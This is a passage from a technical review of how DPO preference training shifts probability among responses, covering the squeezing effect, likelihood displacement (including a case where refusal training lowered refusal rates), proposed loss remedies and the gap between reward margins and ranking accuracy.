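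| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

D had little probability to lose and loses only 0.008, yet A gains 0.103. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which lose about a third of their probability although training never targeted them. Their scores rise, but A's score rises so much more that their probabilities fall. This is called the squeezing effect. When training pushes down A instead, the other three tokens all gain probability.

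Ren and Sutherland proved that the token being pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the remaining tokens always gains. The other tokens can gain or lose, but they are more likely to lose if the distribution has a sharp peak, if the token being pushed down was already unlikely, or if the step is large. Sharp peaks are common in language models because only a few of the many thousands of tokens fit a given context. The push on a token's score does not weaken as the token becomes rarer, because the factor 1 − p_y approaches 1. In DPO, the weight σ(−margin) eventually reduces the push.

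The derivation covers only the downward push on the rejected response in a DPO update. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the upward push on the chosen token cancels the +s · p_i terms and there is no squeezing. Squeezing can still occur after the two responses diverge, because the model then predicts their tokens from different contexts. Ren and Sutherland acknowledged this limit and left the interaction between the two pushes to later work.

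### Tracking responses outside the pair

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on language models by repeatedly measuring the log-probabilities of fixed texts, called probe responses, during training. This needs no sampling, and the texts don't have to be in the training data. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH (a dataset of conversations with an assistant) or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they prepared 14 types of probe response, including the chosen and rejected responses, several paraphrases of each, the model's own answer from before training, answers to other questions, unrelated English sentences and scrambled words.

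Under DPO, log-probabilities fell slowest for chosen responses, faster for their paraphrases, faster still for paraphrases of rejected responses, and fastest for the rejected responses themselves. This order is expected if DPO's upward push on chosen responses and downward push on rejected ones also affect similar text. But even unrelated sentences lost probability quickly, a drop Ren and Sutherland thought too large to come from similarity to the rejected response.

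They found the missing probability in the model's top choices. At each position in a chosen response, they took the token to which the model gave the highest probability, then added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. During SFT, the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen more slowly, from −130 to −90.

This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated. It doesn't identify a response that gained probability, because each top token is predicted from the chosen text, not from the previous top tokens, so the top tokens may not form a sentence together. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such overconfidence makes repeated phrases more common, and some of their DPO-trained models produced repetitive text. The probability of other responses also fell faster when the model had ten epochs of SFT before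 DPO instead of one. This fits the softmax analysis, since longer SFT produces sharper peaks.

Yin and colleagues reused the method on small programming models. For a dataset that preferred correct code, their probes were programs similar to the chosen and rejected ones. For a dataset that preferred efficient code, they added programs that were faster or slower than the chosen one. Under DPO, all of these probes became less likely on both datasets, while the model's top choices became more likely.

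The effects on the models' programs were less uniform. After DPO on the correctness data, the share of test problems solved in at least one of five attempts rose from 9.4 to 11.0 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B and fell from 8.6 to 8.0 percent for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. Yin and colleagues had probed both models, so the same pattern of falling likelihoods accompanied a gain in one and a small loss in the other. SFT on the chosen programs beat DPO on all six models in the full comparison.

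Yin and colleagues expected efficiency to be different because the chosen program is often not the fastest possible, so DPO after SFT might move probability to a faster one. Four of the six models solved more problems efficiently after the extra DPO stage, but only by one or two out of 500, and Magicoder 6.7B solved 13 fewer efficiently. Among programs that passed their tests, the efficient share rose in five of the six models. This gives the idea some support, but the faster programs among the probes also became less likely, so any probability that moved to better solutions went to programs outside the probes.

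### On-policy and off-policy pairs

When a model generates a response, it assigns high probability to most of the tokens, like A and B in the softmax example. Text from a person or another model contains more low-probability tokens, like D. DPO on off-policy pairs therefore pushes down low-probability tokens more often, which makes squeezing worse.

If this explanation is right, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then training with DPO as usual. On Qwen1.5-1.8B, the probability of other responses then fell more slowly during DPO, and the model's top choices gained less probability.

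The text improved too. Before DPO, the model trained on both responses had a 47 percent win rate against the standard one. After four epochs of DPO, its win rate was 69 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 60 percent with Claude 3 Haiku. After six epochs, the win rates were 67 and 54 percent. The comparisons left out repetitive responses, which were less common with the new method, so they may understate the benefit. This is stronger evidence than the curves alone because Ren and Sutherland changed the supposed cause, and both the probes and the win rate moved in the predicted direction.

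Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe a similar process in three parts: the probability of rejected responses falls drastically, training comes to only suppress them, and probability spreads to unseen responses. They demonstrated this in a small network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen responses gained probability at first and then lost it, while the two unseen responses gained probability. The effect was mildest when the chosen and rejected responses both started with a high probability, as on-policy responses would.

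Yan and colleagues' mathematical explanation is less convincing than their demonstration. They argue that as the rejected probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to it can become very large, while the derivative for the chosen response shrinks. But training changes the probabilities only through the network's parameters, and the effect of a parameter change on a probability is proportional to the probability itself, which cancels the growth. In the DPO gradient, the two log-probabilities always have equal weight.

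Yan and colleagues also trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems with all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy chosen and rejected responses. For on-policy pairs, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. Off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and off-policy rejected responses came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 awarded full marks.

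| Chosen response | Rejected response | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Fully on-policy data gave the best results for both models and produced the slowest fall in the log-probability of the rejected responses. The 13B results fit the squeezing account well, since the model got worse only when the rejected responses were off-policy. The 33B results don't fit it, because fully off-policy data came second, ahead of both mixtures. The combinations differ in the quality and style of the solutions, so the table can't isolate the effect of how likely the rejected responses were.

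Concentrating probability can be useful. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that methods that push some responses down, or that sample from the model during training, generally beat methods that only raise the likelihood of good responses in a fixed dataset. The better methods can quickly concentrate probability on a subset of high-reward responses. Their advantage was greatest when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model. Squeezing is risky because it favors the responses the model already preferred, whether or not they are good.

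### When probability moves to the opposite meaning

It is easy to see where the lost probability goes in Razin and colleagues' single-prompt experiments, because the answers are one token long and the probability has few places to go. The table shows which tokens gained probability and how far the chosen token's average probability fell from its starting value to its lowest point.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
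|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | yes | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No, with a leading space | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | yes | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |

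Training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". The tokens that gain most are those aligned with the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. Subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what the words have in common, including the negative meaning of "No" and "Never". Squeezing doesn't explain the result, because the softmax terms cancel when both answers follow the same text.

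The size of the fall in probability does not show how harmful it is. The largest fall in the table, 0.96 for Llama-3-8B, was harmless because the probability went to other ways of writing "yes". The smallest, 0.21 for Gemma-2B trained to prefer "No" over "Never", moved some probability to the opposite answer.

In the second experiment, Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses from the model, and a judge model labeled each one as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. Otherwise, they used a reward model to choose between the two.

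DPO lowered the refusal rates it was meant to raise. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, with similar drops on test prompts. The familiar trade-off between helpfulness and safety does not explain this, because nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness.

The preference pairs were the cause. Because the models were already fairly cautious, both responses were refusals for more than 70 percent of prompts. Such a pair trains the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowers that of the chosen one, and compliant responses can gain probability. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals generally had higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. The refusal rate fell both when Razin and colleagues trained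 only on pairs of two refusals and when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals.

They tried three remedies:

- **Filtering by CHES score.** They kept the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores. This prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 percent gave similar results, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again.
- **Adding an SFT term to the loss.** This rewards the model directly for making the chosen response more likely. It also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
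- **Using curated responses.** They replaced the model's own samples with SORRY-Bench's responses, which came from a range of models and had labels from human raters. The chosen responses then became more likely, and the refusal rate did not fall.

Filtering worked better than adding an SFT term, but it discarded at least 85 percent of the data. Dropping every pair whose two responses have the same label would probably remove many of the same examples, and it requires no embeddings.

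The refusal experiment also complicates the case for on-policy data, because on-policy pairs did the damage and curated off-policy responses avoided it. Sampling from the model avoids pushing down very unlikely text, but if the model nearly always behaves the same way, the sampled pairs have little contrast. A developer who wants to strengthen an existing behavior is especially likely to run into this problem.

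### When the fall is harmless

Most requests have many good answers. If a chosen response loses probability to others that make the same points in different words, or "Yes" simply loses probability to "yes", the log-probability curve falls but readers would see no decline in quality. Razin and colleagues note that DPO and related methods have often improved instruction following and benchmark scores, which suggests that displacement in those settings is often harmless. This can be hard to confirm with probes. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, paraphrases of the chosen responses also lost probability, but a handful of paraphrases is a tiny sample of the possible wordings.

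A fall in the chosen response's probability may even be desirable if that response is worse than what the model already writes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) studied such pairs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, training Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Tülu's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with preference data from much stronger models. The average still rose by 2.1 points when the chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 11.4 points below Tülu.

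In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on chosen responses from weaker models lowered the average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Making those chosen responses more likely was therefore a poor goal. Geng and colleagues argue that the useful information is in the difference between the two responses, which can point toward improvement even when both contain errors, if the chosen one is better on average. They proved a version of this for logistic regression.

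A simpler experiment shows how far a model can move beyond its data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about 5.9 bold section headings per response. Geng and colleagues trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, and the average rose to 81.1, with almost every word a heading. SFT on the three-heading responses instead gave an average of 4.4. DPO had moved probability in the preferred direction, toward more headings, but far past a sensible number and onto a kind of response that appeared nowhere in the pairs.

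These results don't establish that the chosen likelihood fell in the successful runs. Geng and colleagues do report a fall in two runs that failed, where the chosen responses came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. Both chosen and rejected responses became less likely, and Tülu's benchmark average dropped. The researchers suggest that training was pushing down two responses that were both much better than Tülu's own. If that hypothesis is right, comparing the chosen responses with the model's own writing would help in judging whether a fall is worrying.

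### What to sample and what to probe

The most direct check is to have the model answer the same held-out prompts before and during training, then classify the answers by the property that matters, such as whether each answer is a refusal, passes its tests or states the correct fact. This check exposed the problem in the refusal experiment. An average over ordinary prompts could easily have missed it, so the sample should include prompts like the training prompts whose chosen and rejected responses were very similar.

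Sampling often misses rare outputs. If training raises the chance of a dangerous response from one in a million to one in 10,000, there is still about a 90 percent chance that 1,000 samples will contain none. Using that exact response as a probe would show its log-probability rising by 4.6 nats. Useful probes include paraphrases of the chosen response, answers with the opposite meaning, known bad answers and the model's own answers from before training. Comparing how their log-probabilities change is more informative than checking whether any one of them rises or falls, since squeezing can make almost all of them fall together.

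A full-length probe covers only one wording. Tracking the probabilities of a few typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers comes closer to measuring the behavior, because each opening's probability includes every response that begins with it. For one-token answers, a developer can list the probabilities of all possible tokens, which would have revealed the rise of "Yes" immediately.

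## Does stopping the fall make the model better?

If a falling chosen log-probability causes harm, preventing the fall should improve what the model writes. Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent it since 2024, and their results can be used to test this prediction. The tests are imperfect because every method also changes something else.

### Giving the chosen response more weight

DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with equal weight, and most remedies tilt this balance. Write Δ_w and Δ_l for the changes in the two log-probabilities since the reference model, so that DPO's margin is β · (Δ_w − Δ_l). In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was at the start:

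β · [Δ_w − Δ_l − λ · max(0, −Δ_w)]

While the penalty is active, the push on the chosen response has 1 + λ times the weight of the push on the rejected one.

Another option is to keep the DPO loss and add an SFT loss on the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, averaged this term over the response's |y_w| tokens:

loss = −log σ(margin) − α · log π_θ(y_w|x) / |y_w|

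The added term becomes stronger relative to the DPO term as training proceeds, because the DPO part of the gradient shrinks as the margin grows and the added part does not. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and a 100-token response, the chosen response starts with 1.2 times the weight of the rejected one in the gradient, and this rises to about 3.1 times when the margin reaches 3.0.

*DPO-Shift* instead multiplies the rejected reward by a factor f, normally below 1, so the reward margin becomes β · (Δ_w − f · Δ_l). The table shows the effect of one small step on the earlier example pair, whose gradients have squared norms of 4 (chosen) and 9 (rejected) and an inner product of 5.

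| f | Chosen change | Rejected change | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | −1.25 | −4.45 | +3.20 |
| 1 (plain DPO) | −1.00 | −4.00 | +3.00 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 | +2.00 |
| 0.5 | +1.50 | +0.50 | +1.00 |

A lower f keeps the chosen response's log-probability higher but widens its gap from the rejected response's more slowly. This trade-off holds for a single step whenever the inner product is positive but smaller than the rejected response's squared norm. For Llama 3 8B after SFT, the inner product was positive on 71 percent of UltraFeedback test pairs and below the rejected response's squared norm on 82 percent.

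### Mathematics, where few answers are correct

Pang and colleagues studied problems with checkable answers. They used Llama-2-70B-chat to generate 20 or 30 solutions to each training problem, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. The table gives test accuracy in percent after one round of training on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).

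| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the added likelihood term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

On GSM8K, the chosen log-probability fell under plain DPO and rose with the added term. Accuracy was 11 points higher with the term than without it, and SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO both scored well below DPO with the term. SFT alone raised the likelihood of the rejected solutions almost as much as the likelihood of the chosen ones, which may explain its lower accuracy.

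The other two tasks give weaker evidence that the fall hurts accuracy. Under plain DPO, the chosen log-probability rose very slightly on both, and accuracy improved on ARC-Challenge but not on MATH. On MATH, SFT alone came within a point of the combined loss, so most of the combined loss's advantage over DPO could come from extra training on correct solutions. Pang and colleagues were unsure whether the method would carry over to tasks without a clear best answer.

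Developers of large models soon adopted the likelihood term. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives it a coefficient of 0.2, to preserve formatting and keep the chosen log-probability from falling. Meta also excluded special formatting tokens from the DPO loss because it had seen models repeat their endings or stop abruptly. These tokens appear in both responses, so DPO pushes their probabilities up and down at once. NVIDIA added a likelihood term for Nemotron-4 too. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the likelihoods of both responses dropped consistently under DPO, even when the chosen responses were of high quality. Both developers thought the fall worth preventing, but their recipes combine too many changes to show whether preventing it helped. The term is still in use, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the TRL settings for weighting the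 DPO and SFT losses equally.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports the opposite result. The researchers trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B over three rounds to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Partway through the third round, the average log-probability of the chosen responses was −126 with the added term and −166 without it. But the model trained with the term was less accurate, scoring 81.7 percent on GSM8K against 83.9 percent without it, and 49.5 percent on MATH against 51.2 percent. The term also kept the average log-probability of the rejected responses much higher (−222 against −350), so the gap between chosen and rejected responses was about half as wide.

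When the researchers cut the initial SFT from three epochs to 100 steps, the term became useful. After one round, it raised accuracy from 57.8 to 61.0 percent on GSM8K and from 27.9 to 30.1 percent on MATH. They concluded that the term helps when the model is substantially underfitted, meaning it still has a lot to learn from imitating correct solutions. That would explain the benefit for Llama-2-70B-chat, which had no prior SFT on these tasks. It explains less well why the term also helped in the runs that Pang and colleagues started with SFT on the chosen solutions (73.1 percent with the term, 60.3 percent without), unless that SFT was also too weak.

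The learning rate might explain part of the disagreement. Plain DPO severely damaged the Gemma model's reasoning within a few steps at a rate of 10⁻⁶, but improved it at 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 4 × 10⁻⁷ with on-policy data. Pang and colleagues used 7 × 10⁻⁷ on a model ten times larger, and a lower rate for plain DPO might have narrowed the gap they reported.

### Open-ended chat

In chat, the chosen response is only one of many good answers, so making it more likely is less obviously useful. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained three models on UltraFeedback with plain DPO, DPO-Positive and the added likelihood term. The table gives each model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, and the change in its average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

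| Model and measure | Before | DPO | DPO-Positive | Added likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, win rate | 18.2 | 23.7 | 18.2 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, win rate | 18.8 | 21.7 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT, win rate | 4.5 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral, benchmark change | | −2.8 | +0.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama, benchmark change | | −3.3 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| OLMo, benchmark change | | −1.6 | +1.3 | −4.9 |

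Whether DPO-Positive made the model better depends on the test. It raised the benchmark averages slightly but did not raise any win rate above its starting level. Plain DPO had the best win rate of the three methods on every model, but it lowered every benchmark average.

The data may explain why Llama's win rate fell to 4.1 percent with the added term. The term trains the model to imitate UltraFeedback's responses, which come from many different models, some probably weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, almost all the chosen solutions were the model's own and had reached the correct answer.

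*DPO-Shift* tested a range of values of f, and the values that raised the chosen likelihood most gave some of the worst answers. In the main tests, on Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback, a lower f made held-out chosen responses more likely but reduced reward accuracy. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10, every fixed f from 0.5 to 0.75 did worse than plain DPO, both for Llama and for Qwen 2 7B. At 0.5, Llama scored 6.12 against 6.51 for DPO, and Qwen scored 6.15 against 6.88. No fixed value beat DPO on Qwen. Llama reached 6.74 at 0.9 but only 6.44 at 0.95, so some of the variation is probably noise.

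Raising f above 1 was even worse. At 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text. A model can then keep reducing the loss by making both responses less likely, so this is good evidence that an unrestrained fall in both probabilities does damage.

Two other results in *DPO-Shift* are weaker evidence of a better model than they appear. At f = 0.95, the model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is calculated from the average log-probability per token, so the lower value only confirms that these responses were more likely than under DPO. DPO-Shift also consistently beat DPO in the win-rate test when f was close to 1, but the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and took closeness to it into account. This favors a method designed to make that answer more likely.

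Pipano and colleagues derived SquaredPO from their analysis of DPO's optimum. It replaces each log-probability change Δ in the margin with Δ · e^(−Δ). This reduced the fall but did not eliminate it. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 4 percent kept losing it in every later epoch, compared with nearly all under DPO. GPT-4 compared summaries from each trained model with summaries from the starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

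| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

After one epoch, the log-probabilities of the chosen responses had fallen less under SquaredPO than under DPO, but SquaredPO's summaries were no better, and the two models scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. After four epochs, SquaredPO was far ahead of DPO. Even then, the judge barely preferred its summaries to the starting model's, so SquaredPO had mainly kept the model from getting worse.

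The new loss also limits how far the rejected response's log-probability has to move. At the beta of 0.01 in these runs, DPO needs a gap of 300 nats for a margin of 3.0. Under SquaredPO, if the chosen response's log-probability doesn't change, the rejected one's has to fall by only about 4.3 nats. Plain DPO with a much higher beta would have been a useful comparison.

Ren and Sutherland kept the DPO loss unchanged but added the rejected responses to the SFT stage before it. During that stage, the chosen log-probability behaved much as it did in ordinary SFT, while the rejected one rose considerably. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the standard version. After two epochs of DPO, its win rate against the standard version was 65 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 52 percent with Claude 3 Haiku. The gain therefore can't be explained simply by the extra SFT producing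 a better model before DPO. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen log-probability, and the two versions also had different reference models during DPO.

### Vision-language models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, applied the same idea to models that answer questions about images. They suspected that when accurate descriptions lose probability, the model falls back on common phrases and describes things that are not in the image. Like DPO-Shift, ACPO multiplies the rejected reward by a factor below 1, but it recalculates the factor during training:

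factor = (chosen reward − target) / rejected reward

The target is proportional to the combined length of the two responses. If the target is 2.0, a pair with rewards of 1.0 and −2.0 has a factor of 0.5. In practice, the researchers kept the factor between 0.3 and 0.95, so the push on the rejected response weakens only once the margin exceeds the target.

Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 proprietary pairs. Plain DPO ended with a chosen reward near +2 and a rejected reward near −25, whereas ACPO ended near +10 and −20. At their beta of 0.1, a reward of +2 means that the log-probability of the chosen responses was still about 20 nats higher than under the reference model. The chosen reward under DPO had risen early and then fallen from its peak. They call this likelihood displacement, although it does not meet Razin and colleagues'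 definition.

On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are absent from an image, the 14B model scored 88.5 before training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO. DPO-Shift scored 89.0, although its chosen reward rose only about half as much as ACPO's. On the 8B model, DPO and DPO-Shift both scored 86.9, while ACPO scored 89.3. ACPO clearly helped, but these scores don't closely follow how much the chosen reward rose. Huang and colleagues also ran a preference test, in which the judge again used the chosen responses as its standard.

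### What a clean test would hold fixed

None of these studies isolates the effect of stopping the fall in likelihood. The added likelihood term also trains the model further on the chosen answers, DPO-Shift and ACPO weaken the push to make rejected answers less likely, and SquaredPO restrains both the chosen and rejected likelihoods. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* reports gains on three models from changing the optimizer instead of the loss, but this too affects more than the chosen response. CHES filtering and the SFT term in the refusal experiment have the same limitation.

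Im and colleagues came closest with a method called N-DPO, which penalizes changes in the combined probability of the two responses:

λ · (log [(p_w + p_l) / (p_w,ref + p_l,ref)])²

Here p_w and p_l are length-normalized probabilities, the geometric means of each response's token probabilities. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chosen likelihood stayed roughly level. N-DPO beat DPO on all three models in both the AlpacaEval 2 win rate (25.5, 25.0 and 9.9 percent) and the benchmark average. N-DPO also averages log-probabilities over tokens within the DPO loss. Im and colleagues tested that change alone by setting λ to zero, and AlpacaEval performance was worse.

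This is the best evidence that limiting the fall can help in chat, although the benefit may come from only a few tokens. Under DPO, the largest drop for any token in a response was typically about 10 nats, while most tokens changed by less than 2.5. N-DPO mainly reduced the large drops, which might improve the text regardless of what happens to the response's total log-probability. The same penalty gave mixed results with SimPO, and it lowered Llama's win rate from 26.7 to 25.5 percent.

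A cleaner test would use the same starting model, pairs and optimizer in every run, and compare checkpoints that have the same held-out margin. An extra penalty could hold the average of the two implicit rewards at 0 in one run, −2 in another and −5 in a third without conflicting with the DPO loss, which depends only on the margin between them. If the fall itself is harmful, quality should be worse in the runs with lower averages. The judges should not see the dataset's chosen responses, and the models' answers should be of similar length.

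An experiment on mathematics could apply the likelihood term to a correct solution to the same problem from outside the pair. If accuracy improved as much as it does with the term on the chosen solution, but the logged probability of the chosen solution rose less, the benefit would probably come from training on correct solutions.

Holding the model's overall drift fixed would be harder. On fresh pairs sampled from the reference model, the mean margin and the KL divergence together determine the mean chosen reward, so no experiment can change that reward while keeping the other two the same. Off-policy pairs avoid this constraint, but their chosen responses may be worse than the model's own. If so, making them more likely could harm the model for an unrelated reason.

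## Do margins and accuracy show that the model has learned the preference?

A model can have a positive margin on almost every pair and still assign a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one in most of them. In the three-pair example, pair B had a positive margin, but the log-probability of its rejected response was still 30 nats higher than that of its chosen response.

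### The loss needed to correct a pair

Chen and colleagues worked out exactly when training has put a pair in the right order. Let c be the reference model's preference for the rejected response, in nats:

c = log π_ref(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)

The margin is β times the distance the log-probability gap has moved, and the chosen response draws level when the gap has moved by c. The order is therefore right if and only if the margin is at least βc, which is the same as

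loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

The table gives the threshold for several values of c when beta is 0.1.

| c (nats) | Margin needed | Loss needed | Gradient weight at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2.0 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 80 | 8.0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

A pair counts as correct for reward accuracy when its loss is below 0.693, but the loss threshold for ranking accuracy varies by pair. A pair with c = 40 must reach a loss of about 0.018 to be ranked correctly, and by then its gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018. For comparison, the average held-out loss in the Zephyr run was 0.53 near the end of the first pass. A pair that the reference model already ranks correctly by 20 nats stays in the right order until its loss exceeds 2.1, so training can greatly weaken the model's preference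 for the chosen response without affecting ranking accuracy.

A smaller beta raises the loss threshold but doesn't make the task easier. With a beta of 0.01, the loss on the pair with c = 40 only has to fall to 0.51, but the gap between its chosen and rejected log-probabilities must still move by 40 nats.

Gaps of this size are common. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between chosen and rejected log-probabilities for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs derived from UltraFeedback, and found a standard deviation of 47 nats. They also report that 45.5 percent of the pairs violate an assumption they consider necessary for DPO to match reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is roughly the share of pairs that the model ranked wrongly before training, because the average reward difference in their calculation was equivalent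 to only 0.2 nats.

Even perfect training could leave such a pair in the wrong order. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, the ideal DPO solution moves the gap by

log[α / (1 − α)] / β

At a beta of 0.1, agreement among three in four raters justifies moving the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities by only 11 nats. Moving it by 40 requires 98 percent agreement. Chen and colleagues show that the same formula holds for reinforcement learning with the true reward, so the limit comes from the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which both methods share. Identity preference optimization has a more rigid limit. Its loss is lowest when the gap has moved by exactly 1/(2τ) nats, where τ is its equivalent of beta. With τ = 0.1 that is 5 nats, so if the reference model favors the rejected response by 40 nats (c = 40), the loss can reach zero while the trained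 model still favors it by 35.

Chen and colleagues used the formula to estimate the ranking accuracy that perfect training would achieve on AlpacaFarm, based on the votes of several raters on each pair. For Zephyr, the estimates ranged from 90 to 100 percent depending on beta, while the observed accuracy was 42 percent. The lowest estimates seem too high, because at a beta of 10, the largest they tried, perfect training would change the log-probability gap between the two responses by only 0.7 nats, even if the raters were unanimous. At a beta of 0.1, the change could be 69 nats, so a large shortfall in accuracy is still plausible at the betas developers normally use.

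### How often DPO corrects the order

Chen and colleagues tested open models, including Zephyr 7B before and after DPO. The table shows Zephyr's ranking accuracy in percent on random samples of 1,000 examples from HH-RLHF (also called Anthropic-HH), Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit answers), AlpacaFarm, and Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise (machine-generated).

| Dataset | Sums, before DPO | Sums, after DPO | Averages, before DPO | Averages, after DPO |
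|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 46.2 | 46.5 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 23.5 | 23.4 | 43.9 | 42.5 |
| AlpacaFarm | 41.5 | 42.1 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 78.9 | 79.6 | 94.3 | 95.1 |

DPO changed the figures by at most about a point. Length probably explains why accuracy with summed log-probabilities is so low on Stanford Human Preferences, but averaging over tokens brings accuracy on the first three datasets only close to chance. Three other preference-tuned models (Llama 2 7B Chat, Tülu 2 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT) gave similar results. With sums, all four models scored below 50 percent on every dataset except the synthetic one, where they scored between 75 and 80 percent.

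The figures for UltraFeedback are far lower, at 1 to 2 percent, but Chen and colleagues used a stricter test. The model had to put all four responses to a prompt in the right order, which random guessing would achieve about 4 percent of the time.

To see how rankings change during training, they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, three times each, and followed random samples of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe most fully, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. Until then, it mostly widened the margins of pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy did not improve substantially until the model was badly overfitted.

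The model had trained on these pairs, so poor generalization can't explain the result. The theorem can explain it, because most of the pairs ranked correctly after training were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly. Pairs with a large c also tended to be much longer, while the easy pairs usually had a chosen response that was clearly better. All nine runs used the same dataset, although the theorem applies to any pair.

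### Does the order matter?

A good model may not need to rank these pairs correctly, because it may give a third response a higher probability than either. For example, it might give the chosen response a log-probability of −150, the rejected one −110, and an excellent answer of its own −40. The ranking is wrong, but the model will almost never write either response. A ranking also compares two exact wordings, so a poor short answer can easily outrank a better long one. The chosen response may also be worse than the model's own answer, as in some of Geng and colleagues' experiments.

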